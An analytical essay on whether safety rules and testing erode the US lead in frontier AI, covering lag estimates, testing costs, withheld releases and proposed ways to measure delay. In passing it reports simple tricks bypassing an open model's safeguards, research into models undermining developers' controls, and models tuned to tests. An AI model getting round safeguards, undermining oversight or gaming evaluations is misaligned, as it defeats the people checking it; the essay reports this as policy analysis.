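Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued in the 1990s that strict environmental rules could help the companies they covered. Pollution is often wasted material, so a company that has to reduce it may find a cheaper way to work. Porter and Claas van der Linde gave the example of Dutch flower growers, whose fertilizer and pesticides were polluting the soil and groundwater. Under strict rules, the growers began raising flowers in greenhouses with recirculated water, which cut their costs and improved the flowers. A company that adapts early could also sell its methods abroad when other countries adopt similar rules.

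Other economists replied that a company shouldn't need a law to make it save money. Companies do miss opportunities, but a regulator would have to be better at spotting them than the people running the business. The flower growers are also a single success story that Porter and van der Linde chose to illustrate their argument.

Abiri supports AI regulation by citing Porter's work and Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review of many statistical studies. The review found that environmental rules have small negative effects on trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers affect where companies invest much more than these rules do. The rules also encourage companies to invent cleaner technology, but the benefits don't appear large enough to cover the companies' cost of complying,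 so the review does not support the stronger form of Porter's claim.

The gain can be modest, as it was with Europe's carbon market, which makes power plants and factories pay for their emissions. Calel and Dechezleprêtre compared companies in the market with similar companies outside it. The market raised the covered companies' low-carbon patents by up to 10 percent without reducing their other patents. These companies were a small part of the economy, so low-carbon patents in Europe as a whole rose by only about 1 percent.

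### When a cost to companies becomes a loss for a country

Most of these studies find that rules impose some cost on the companies they cover, but the amount varies enormously. Proving that a drug works, for example, is far more expensive than setting up a works council. Young and small companies usually find it hardest to pay, because many of the costs are the same for companies of any size.

Whether a rule makes a country fall behind its rivals depends largely on whether they have to pay for it too. Suppose a rule adds $60 million to the cost of each new drug sold in a country. A home company and a foreign company that each sell ten new drugs there both pay $600 million, and neither gains an advantage. If the foreign company sells only five there, it pays $300 million, so the home company is $300 million worse off by comparison. But if the rule covers research done in the country instead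 of drugs sold there, the foreign company pays nothing. The American limits on stem cell funding applied to research done in the country, which helps explain why foreign laboratories could move ahead for a few years.

Gains at one company can also offset losses at another in the same country. If a rule drives ten small companies out of business and a larger domestic competitor hires their researchers and takes on their customers, a study of the small companies would find severe damage, but the country might lose very little to its rivals. It might still lose some ideas that only the small companies would have tried.

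The size of the market also matters. Almost every large drug company wanted to sell in the United States, so it had to meet American standards wherever it was based. A small country with equally strict rules has much less influence over foreign rivals, because they can choose not to sell there.

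## What has safety cost frontier AI developers so far?

Economists have compared drug approvals and phone apps before and after a law, but nobody has done the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The rules are too new and the companies too few. Researchers do have estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones, plus scattered evidence of what developers spend or give up to make their models safer.

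### How far behind are Chinese models?

The newest estimate is that open-weight models are about three months behind proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of open-weight models on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December 3 its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

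Small choices in method change the measured lag. Raschka dates a model from the day its weights become public, which for K3.1 Pro was November 4, and gets a lag of 64 days at release. But Moonshot had released the model on October 23, and using that date gives 52 days. Some open-weight models are American, and the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger gap in the spring. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks. Its analysis assumed that the chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it scored ability on a scale where 200 more points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the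 odds of solving any given task. DeepSeek's model was roughly as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results had put the model only two months behind. The difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science exam, DeepSeek's model got 90 percent and GPT-5.5 got 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, DeepSeek's model got 44 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, because the questions end up in training data. In an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

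Other sources measure the gap between open and closed models differently. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks a model can finish, measured by the time they take a person. The best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. Since that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the open ones were about 4.4 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and other computer security skills.

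| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model (Chinese) with public American models, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open with closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Open-weight with closed models, computer security | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
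| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, April 2026 | 8 months |

Gaps sound much smaller when expressed as percentages. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reported a difference of 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent. Such figures depend on the scale. On the index that Raschka used, K3.1 Pro is 8 percent below Claude Fable 5.2.

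A single model can also look level with the frontier or far behind it, depending on the test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a test of web page design and other front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes, found K3 significantly worse than the newest American models at hacking. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

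The gap in hacking has since been harder to dismiss. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on offensive tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the new Kimi then performed about as well as a model Anthropic released in June, so the lag has stayed about the same while both sides improved.

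All of these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released, as Raschka acknowledges. Suppose an American company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and a Chinese company does so for one. If the American model is released three months before a comparable Chinese one, it was finished five months before. Safety testing can cause this kind of error, because when an American developer holds a finished model back for another month of tests, the public gap shrinks by a month even if its researchers lose no time.

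### The price of testing

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has made the most explicit estimate of what safety rules cost. The American proposals he considered would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government if so. Two nonprofits that already do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as training.

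People at AI companies told Alexander that the real burden lay in complexity, staff and delay, and suggested it equaled about 1 percent of training costs. Alexander adds another 1 percent for the rules he expects activists to ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. These are informed guesses, and nobody has checked them against a company's accounts.

The time spent on safety is harder to measure than the money. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned before releasing it in March 2023. Much of that time would have been needed anyway, since the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also teaches it to follow ordinary ones. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models. The drop suggests that companies under competitive pressure see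 testing as a significant delay. It also means that a low safety tax partly reflects less testing.

### Performance given up

Safety training appears to have only a small effect on a model's general ability. GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent on a set of multiple-choice exams before OpenAI trained it using people's ratings of its answers, and 74.0 percent afterward. That training served several purposes besides safety, so the result shows that a model can be trained to refuse some requests without losing general ability, but not that every safety method has so little effect.

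Filters that screen a model's conversations use extra computing power. An early version of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, published in January 2025, raised the cost of running a model by 23.7 percent and blocked an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. The company's engineers worked to reduce that cost, and a year later they had a design that added about 1 percent.

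Removing a dangerous skill is different, because the developer intends the loss of capability. For example, a developer can leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data so that the model is worse at hacking. If the model is open-weight, though, anyone who downloads it can try to train the missing skill back in. The model also becomes less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it.

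### Releases held back

The largest known sacrifice of 2026 was probably Anthropic's decision not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The company announced the model in April and described it as the first that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted organizations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

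About five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model similarly skilled at cyberattacks. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, simple tricks got around its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same tricks never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison. CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 highly for cyber capability in an assessment published twelve days earlier.

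The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders five months before a rival could undo its effect. Its cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. The company lost sales of its best model, but customers could not buy an equally capable one from a Chinese rival during those months either, and some presumably paid for another Claude model. A developer that is short of chips also loses less by withholding a model that is expensive to run, because it can use the chips to serve other models. Most importantly, limiting who could buy Mythos Preview did not stop Anthropic's researchers from using it or building its successors.

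### Did Anthropic give up part of its lead?

Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. He gives no figures in the passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, and refers readers to one of his own posts on X.

Some public evidence suggests that safety decisions have set back frontier AI developers commercially. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known name in the industry, while Claude reached the public in March 2023. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, later said this had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue, a noticeable share for a company then taking in about $5 billion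 a year. Anthropic later lost its government business in a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's 2022 delay in releasing Claude is the most useful of these cases for judging whether restraint loses a developer its lead, because a direct competitor took the market. If the delay did lose Anthropic its lead, the company had regained it four years later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay otherwise hostile to Amodei, describes Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock market listing on the way. But we can't know how much larger the company would be if it had released Claude first, and we would be less likely to hear about a company that made a similar sacrifice and later failed.

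Karpf takes a less flattering view of the same success. He argues that the company asking everyone to slow down is already ahead, and that a general slowdown would help it stay there. He grants that commercial incentives can push companies into a race to the bottom.

Mowshowitz accepts that some of the sacrifices were real but not that they validate Anthropic's strategy. He writes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. A forced choice shouldn't count as a sacrifice. As an example of less admirable conduct, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill. He also points out that by racing to build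 superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic makes others race as well, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

Another difficulty in counting these costs is that caution may also attract researchers and customers, in which case lost sales alone would overstate its cost. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once they heard this. Such practices sometimes attract customers too.

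### What binds Chinese developers

China restricts the release of chatbots more than the United States does, though people who argue that safety will make America lose its lead assume a rival with fewer restraints. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which includes any general chatbot. American developers need no such permission. California's law, in force since January 2026, mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

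A Chinese technical standard issued in 2024 sets out how a company should prepare for the assessment. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion of the state to discrimination and stolen trade secrets. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The company may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful. Regulators then test the model themselves.

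The prior approval that held up Baidu's chatbot in 2023 applies only to services for the public in mainland China. A company can train a model, use it for its own research or offer it only to foreigners without passing the assessment. The tests also focus mainly on what a model says, and a model can avoid every forbidden political topic while helping someone break into a power company's computers. GLM-5.3, for example, has weak safeguards against hacking.

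So Chinese developers face more regulation before a public release than American developers do, and at least some of them spend less on preventing catastrophic misuse. Nobody has measured which burden is larger. American chip controls also slow Chinese developers, almost certainly more than either country's safety rules do.

### Is 2 percent too small to matter?

Alexander argues that safety rules would do little to shrink the United States' lead over China in the AI race. When he wrote, the United States had about ten times China's computing power. If safety rules add 2 percent to the cost of training, an American company that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large. He estimates that a tenfold advantage is a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2 percent cost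 shortens it by three to six days.

By comparison, he cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed large sales. He thinks people who oppose safety rules because of China but support chip sales have their priorities backward. Safety rules might even help the United States, he argues, because requirements to secure data centers make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models.

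Alexander also considers a case in which his estimate is ten times too low and there are eventually ten such rules. If each rule added 10 percent to training costs, those costs would at least double, and the tenfold advantage would shrink to fivefold or less. He agrees that this could tip a close race. His estimate covers disclosure, testing and audits, but not a deliberate slowdown like the one Amodei has since proposed. If a lab has to wait a month for a result, buying 2 percent more chips won't make up for the delay.

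The best reply to Alexander starts from Amodei's observation that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If the pace of progress doubles every six months, it will be 16 times as fast in two years. A country one month behind would then be missing the equivalent of 16 months of progress at today's pace. A delay too small to notice now could by then leave a country unable to defend its networks.

Accelerating progress is a good reason to care about short delays, but it doesn't make a 2 percent slowdown grow. If every step of research takes 2 percent longer, so does the whole path, even if progress accelerates steeply. A milestone that was 24 months away would arrive about two weeks late, and a rival three months behind would still be about two and a half months behind.

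The result is very different if testing interrupts the research. Suppose a lab builds a new generation of models every four months, using each to help create the next, and a rule forbids its researchers to use a new model until a month of tests is complete. Each generation now takes five months. Two years of work takes two and a half, and the extra six months is twice the lead that Raschka measured. The same month of tests wouldn't delay the research if it came between internal use and public release. But some of the dangers that worry Amodei arise inside the company before any release, so testing at that later stage can't address them.

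How much of that six-month delay would become a relative slowdown depends on where the rival's progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and American companies could do something about it. If Chinese developers depend very little on American models, a six-month delay would put them ahead.

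### The four conditions so far

The evidence mainly concerns the first condition, that safety slows the program. Testing and safeguards have cost developers money, and caution has delayed or limited particular products, but there is no good evidence that it has slowed research at the leading American companies. In September, Amodei complained that progress had become drastically faster.

The evidence on the second condition is mixed, because Chinese companies face stricter approval rules but weaker demands to prevent misuse. The third can only be tested indirectly. Some measures show the gap narrowing since 2025. Safety constraints on American companies could explain this, but so could copying, better Chinese research or a different choice of benchmarks. GLM-5.3 caught up with a model whose release Anthropic had restricted, but Anthropic had newer models by then. On the fourth condition,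 nobody has yet shown that a few months' difference between public models changed which country was more secure.

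## What evidence would settle the claim for frontier AI?

Nobody can yet say whether safety constraints have cost American AI developers any of their lead, partly because the companies keep the most useful records private. An investigator who could see those records would look for different things under each of the four conditions:

| Condition | Would support it | Would count against it | Who holds the data |
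|---|---|---|---|
| The constraint slows the program | Researchers stop and wait for safety reviews, and new models take longer to develop | Reviews run alongside other work, and research keeps its pace | Developers and the evaluators they admit |
| It slows the rival less | Chinese models arrive on schedule while American ones slip | Chinese models slip by about as much | Chinese developers, and American companies that detect copying |
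| The resulting gap lasts | The lost ground is still missing after several generations of models | The gap returns to its earlier trend | Benchmark groups and government institutes |
| The gap changes who gains or is secure | Customers switch, or attackers break defenses that a newer model would have strengthened | Sales and security hardly change | Companies and governments, which keep much of it secret |

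The second condition depends heavily on copying, and restricted releases can help test how much copying matters. When a company keeps a model from the public, rivals can't easily train on its answers. If Chinese developers rely on that method, they should take longer to match restricted models than public ones. One Chinese developer matched the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, in about five months, which is no longer than usual. This weakly suggests that the developer didn't need access to the model, but it is a single, unusual case. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of Anthropic models, which rivals might have found hard to match even with access.

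### Release logs

The best evidence on the first condition would be a dated log of every task each model's release depended on. The company would record when it finished training the model, when its own researchers began using it, when each safety test and other required task started and ended, and when customers got access. Suppose safety tests end 30 days after training. If the chips needed to serve customers are ready on day 25, the tests delay the release by five days, but if the chips aren't ready until day 35, the tests don't delay it at all.

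Staff would have to record the reason for each delay when it happened, because companies may later have a motive to exaggerate the role of safety, such as wanting credit for their sacrifices or lobbying against a safety law. The records should also cover models released on time, unlike the Pentagon's study of weapons programs, which covered only delayed ones.

A June 2026 executive order could delay the release of frontier models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing up to 30 days before a release for the government to examine a model. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A log would show how many of the 30 days overlap with tests the company would have run anyway. Comparing developers that take part with those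 that don't could be misleading, because Newsday reported that participation is voluntary, and the companies that expect the least trouble may be the ones that join.

Companies may refuse to publish such logs. Between August and October 2026, the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, and on December 4 White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

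Anthropic said it redacted the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That is slight evidence on the second condition, since the company evidently thinks rivals would gain from seeing its work. A list of dates and reasons would reveal much less than training data does. Evaluators could also wait several months and publish only the total days lost to each cause.

### Companies just above and below a legal threshold

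California's law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds. The European Union presumes that a model trained using more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk.

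Aghion and colleagues measured the burden of French labor law by looking at firms with just under 50 employees. Researchers could similarly look for AI models trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold at which extra duties begin. An unusual cluster there would suggest that developers would rather train a weaker model than take on those duties. Researchers could also check whether companies just above a threshold take longer to release their next model than companies just below it.

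The main confound is growth. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue is probably hiring quickly and buying more chips, which could hide any delay the law caused. There are also far fewer AI developers than French firms, and most don't publish how many calculations they use. California's calculation threshold is a poor one to study because a developer that stays below it has probably already left the frontier. The European threshold is better to study because it is ten times lower and covers more models.

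Developers also sell many of the same models in Europe and the United States, so researchers could compare each model's launch dates in the two markets. But a later European launch might be due to privacy or competition law instead of AI rules, and it wouldn't mean that research had slowed.

These laws mostly require companies to assess risks, take precautions and report. If they cause no measurable delay, that would suggest similar laws won't either, but we would still know little about the effects of limiting the speed of AI development directly.

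### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The access OpenAI is offering is narrower than Anthropic's. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, on terms "not comparable" to an employee's. Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

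The comparison group is other large American developers, but several of them have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, just eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. After that, researchers can only compare companies that give evaluators more access with companies that give them less.

The main confound is that Anthropic volunteered while its research was speeding up. METR estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. Anthropic could therefore extend its lead over competitors even if the evaluators slowed it somewhat.

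An outside evaluation probably causes little delay by itself. METR's study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, plus about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Evaluators could cause a longer delay if they found a problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a finding like that led a company to stop and add safeguards, the log should include the lost time.

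None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to measure delay, though they could record dates with little extra effort. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, METR will look for misbehavior in a large training run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models.

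Publishing the dates would be harder. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models where a delay would most affect research. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December they agreed that by December 31 each company would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, and that by January 31 it would have minimum standards for those controls. The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways (The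 Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing of the Accord but didn't sign it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*), so they are the obvious comparison group. If the Accord slows the companies that signed it, Microsoft's and Amazon's own models should gain on the signatories' models during 2027.

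The main confound is that the two groups are closely connected. Microsoft and Amazon have both invested in companies that signed, and both sell those companies' models to their own customers. If the Accord delayed OpenAI or Anthropic, it might hurt Microsoft and Amazon too.

It may also be hard to tell whether the Accord has constrained anyone. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If the signatories don't slow down, the commitments may be easy to keep, or the companies may have done very little to keep them. To tell which, researchers would have to record what each company did.

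Chinese developers are the better comparison group for the national question, but the United States tightened its chip controls six weeks before the first deadline. If those controls slowed Chinese developers, the comparison could hide any American slowdown caused by the Accord.

### Europe's postponed rules

Delaying a constraint can be as informative as imposing one. The EU's duties for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as screening job applicants and scoring loans, were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that they will now start in December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the EU moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

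The comparison group is European companies whose AI products fall outside the high-risk rules, such as translation software. If the rules were holding companies back, investment and new products should now grow faster in hiring and lending software than in translation. The main confound is that many companies had prepared for the August 2026 date and already paid much of the cost of complying, while others may hold back because they expect the rules to arrive in 2027 anyway.

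Between December 2027 and August 2028, the rules will cover hiring software but not AI in medical devices, which allows a second comparison. Neither comparison would provide much evidence about frontier AI, because these rules apply to particular uses rather than to training the most capable models. The rules also cover foreign companies that sell in Europe, so a slowdown in European sales wouldn't by itself mean that European companies had lost ground.

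### Measuring the gap before and after a rule

The most direct study would measure how far American models lead Chinese ones before a rule begins and again afterward. Suppose each estimate is accurate to within two months, 19 times out of 20, and the rule slows American developers by one month relative to Chinese ones. The change between the two estimates includes both errors, so it is accurate only to within √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 months. If the measured lead falls from seven months to six, the true change could be anything from a 3.8-month loss to a 1.8-month gain, so one comparison can't detect the rule's effect.

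Repeating the measurements helps if their errors are independent:

| Measurements before and after | Margin of error if errors are independent | Margin if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 2.8 months | 2.8 months |
| 4 each | 1.4 months | 2.2 months |
| 8 each | 1.0 month | 2.1 months |
| 17 each | 0.7 months | 2.1 months |
| 100 each | 0.3 months | 2.0 months |

A researcher with eight independent measurements on each side of the rule would detect a real one-month loss about half the time. With 17 on each side, the chance rises to about four in five.

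The last column assumes that half of the variance, the average squared error, is common to every measurement in the same period. Measurements share errors because there are few leading models. If one Chinese company trains its newest model to do well on popular tests, every index that uses those tests will make China look closer until the next model appears. Measuring the same model again doesn't remove that error, so the margin never falls below two months. If a new leading Chinese model appears every three months, eight separate measurements take two years, so the study needs two years before the rule and two after.

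Copying makes the effect even harder to find. If the rule delays American developers by a month, and Chinese developers by three-quarters of a month because they have less to copy, the gap shrinks by only a quarter of a month. Detecting a change a quarter as large takes 16 times as many measurements, or 128 on each side for an even chance of finding it. Such a small change would be good news for supporters of the rule, but nobody could distinguish it from no change. Comparing American companies with one another has the same problem, since they also copy methods and hire each other's researchers.

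Real estimates may be less accurate than the example assumes. In April, DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. CAISI estimated from its tests that the model was eight months behind.

Even with inside access, the effect of a safety rule could be too small to measure. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reported that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A rule that cut the pace of progress by a tenth would lower 1.9 to about 1.7, a change far too small to detect in those data.

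Researchers could reduce some of the error by using private tests, and by choosing the tests and how to date models before they see any results. They could also compare the results with those for skills that a rule doesn't affect. If a rule restricts only work on hacking, the gap in mathematics gives some idea of how the gap in hacking would have changed without the rule.

### Predictions to make in advance

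Someone who thinks the United States will lose its lead because of restraint could predict that the gap on CAISI's private tests will shrink by at least three months by the end of 2027. They could also predict that Microsoft and Amazon will gain on the companies that signed the Accord, and that release logs will record safety reviews stopping research for more than a month a year.

Scott Alexander estimates that safety rules add 1 to 2 percent to training costs, which suggests a much smaller delay. If reviews add a similar percentage to research time, they should delay research by no more than about a week a year. OpenAI warns that development moves to wherever oversight is lightest. If so, researchers should leave places that adopt strict rules and companies should build new data centers elsewhere, both of which can be counted.

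Amodei wrote in September that companies could coordinate on pacing "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To make this a testable prediction, he would have to say how large he thinks the lead is and how far it could shrink, and by what date, before he would call the plan a failure. The suggestion in *America First* that slower American labs would slow open models elsewhere is easier to test. If it is right, the next leading Chinese model after an American delay should arrive later than expected from the earlier trend.

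A correct prediction is weak evidence if the other side also thought the outcome fairly likely. Suppose a critic of safety rules gives an 80 percent chance that the gap will shrink by the end of 2027, and a supporter gives 50 percent because Chinese research is improving anyway. If the gap does shrink, someone who started at 50 percent confidence in the critic's view should rise only to about 62 percent (80 ÷ 130). Predictions about release logs would be a better test, because few things other than a safety rule would make researchers stop and wait for a safety test.

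### What the data can't answer

Data can help show how much a lead matters. Sales records would show how much more customers pay for a model that is a few months newer. A government could also give one team of defenders the newest American model and another team a model eight months older, then have the same attackers try to break into both networks. If the second team did nearly as well, an eight-month lead would help defenders less than many people suppose.

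No exercise can determine how much risk of losing control of AI a government should accept to reduce the risk of Chinese domination. People who agree on every measurement could still disagree about which outcome is worse or how likely each is. Neither outcome has happened, so there is no past rate from which to estimate its probability.

Past data also can't rule out a sudden jump in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines why Mythos Preview scored so far above the earlier trend. If the reason was its unusual size, later models may return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also have tuned the model to its internal tests, which would make the jump look larger than it was. But according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

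A one-month delay usually matters little, but it might matter a great deal if a rival makes a large jump in capability that month. An average over ordinary months can't be used to predict when the next jump will come or which country will make it. A jump would also make skipping a safety test more dangerous, because the company would be using a much more capable model that nobody had checked.
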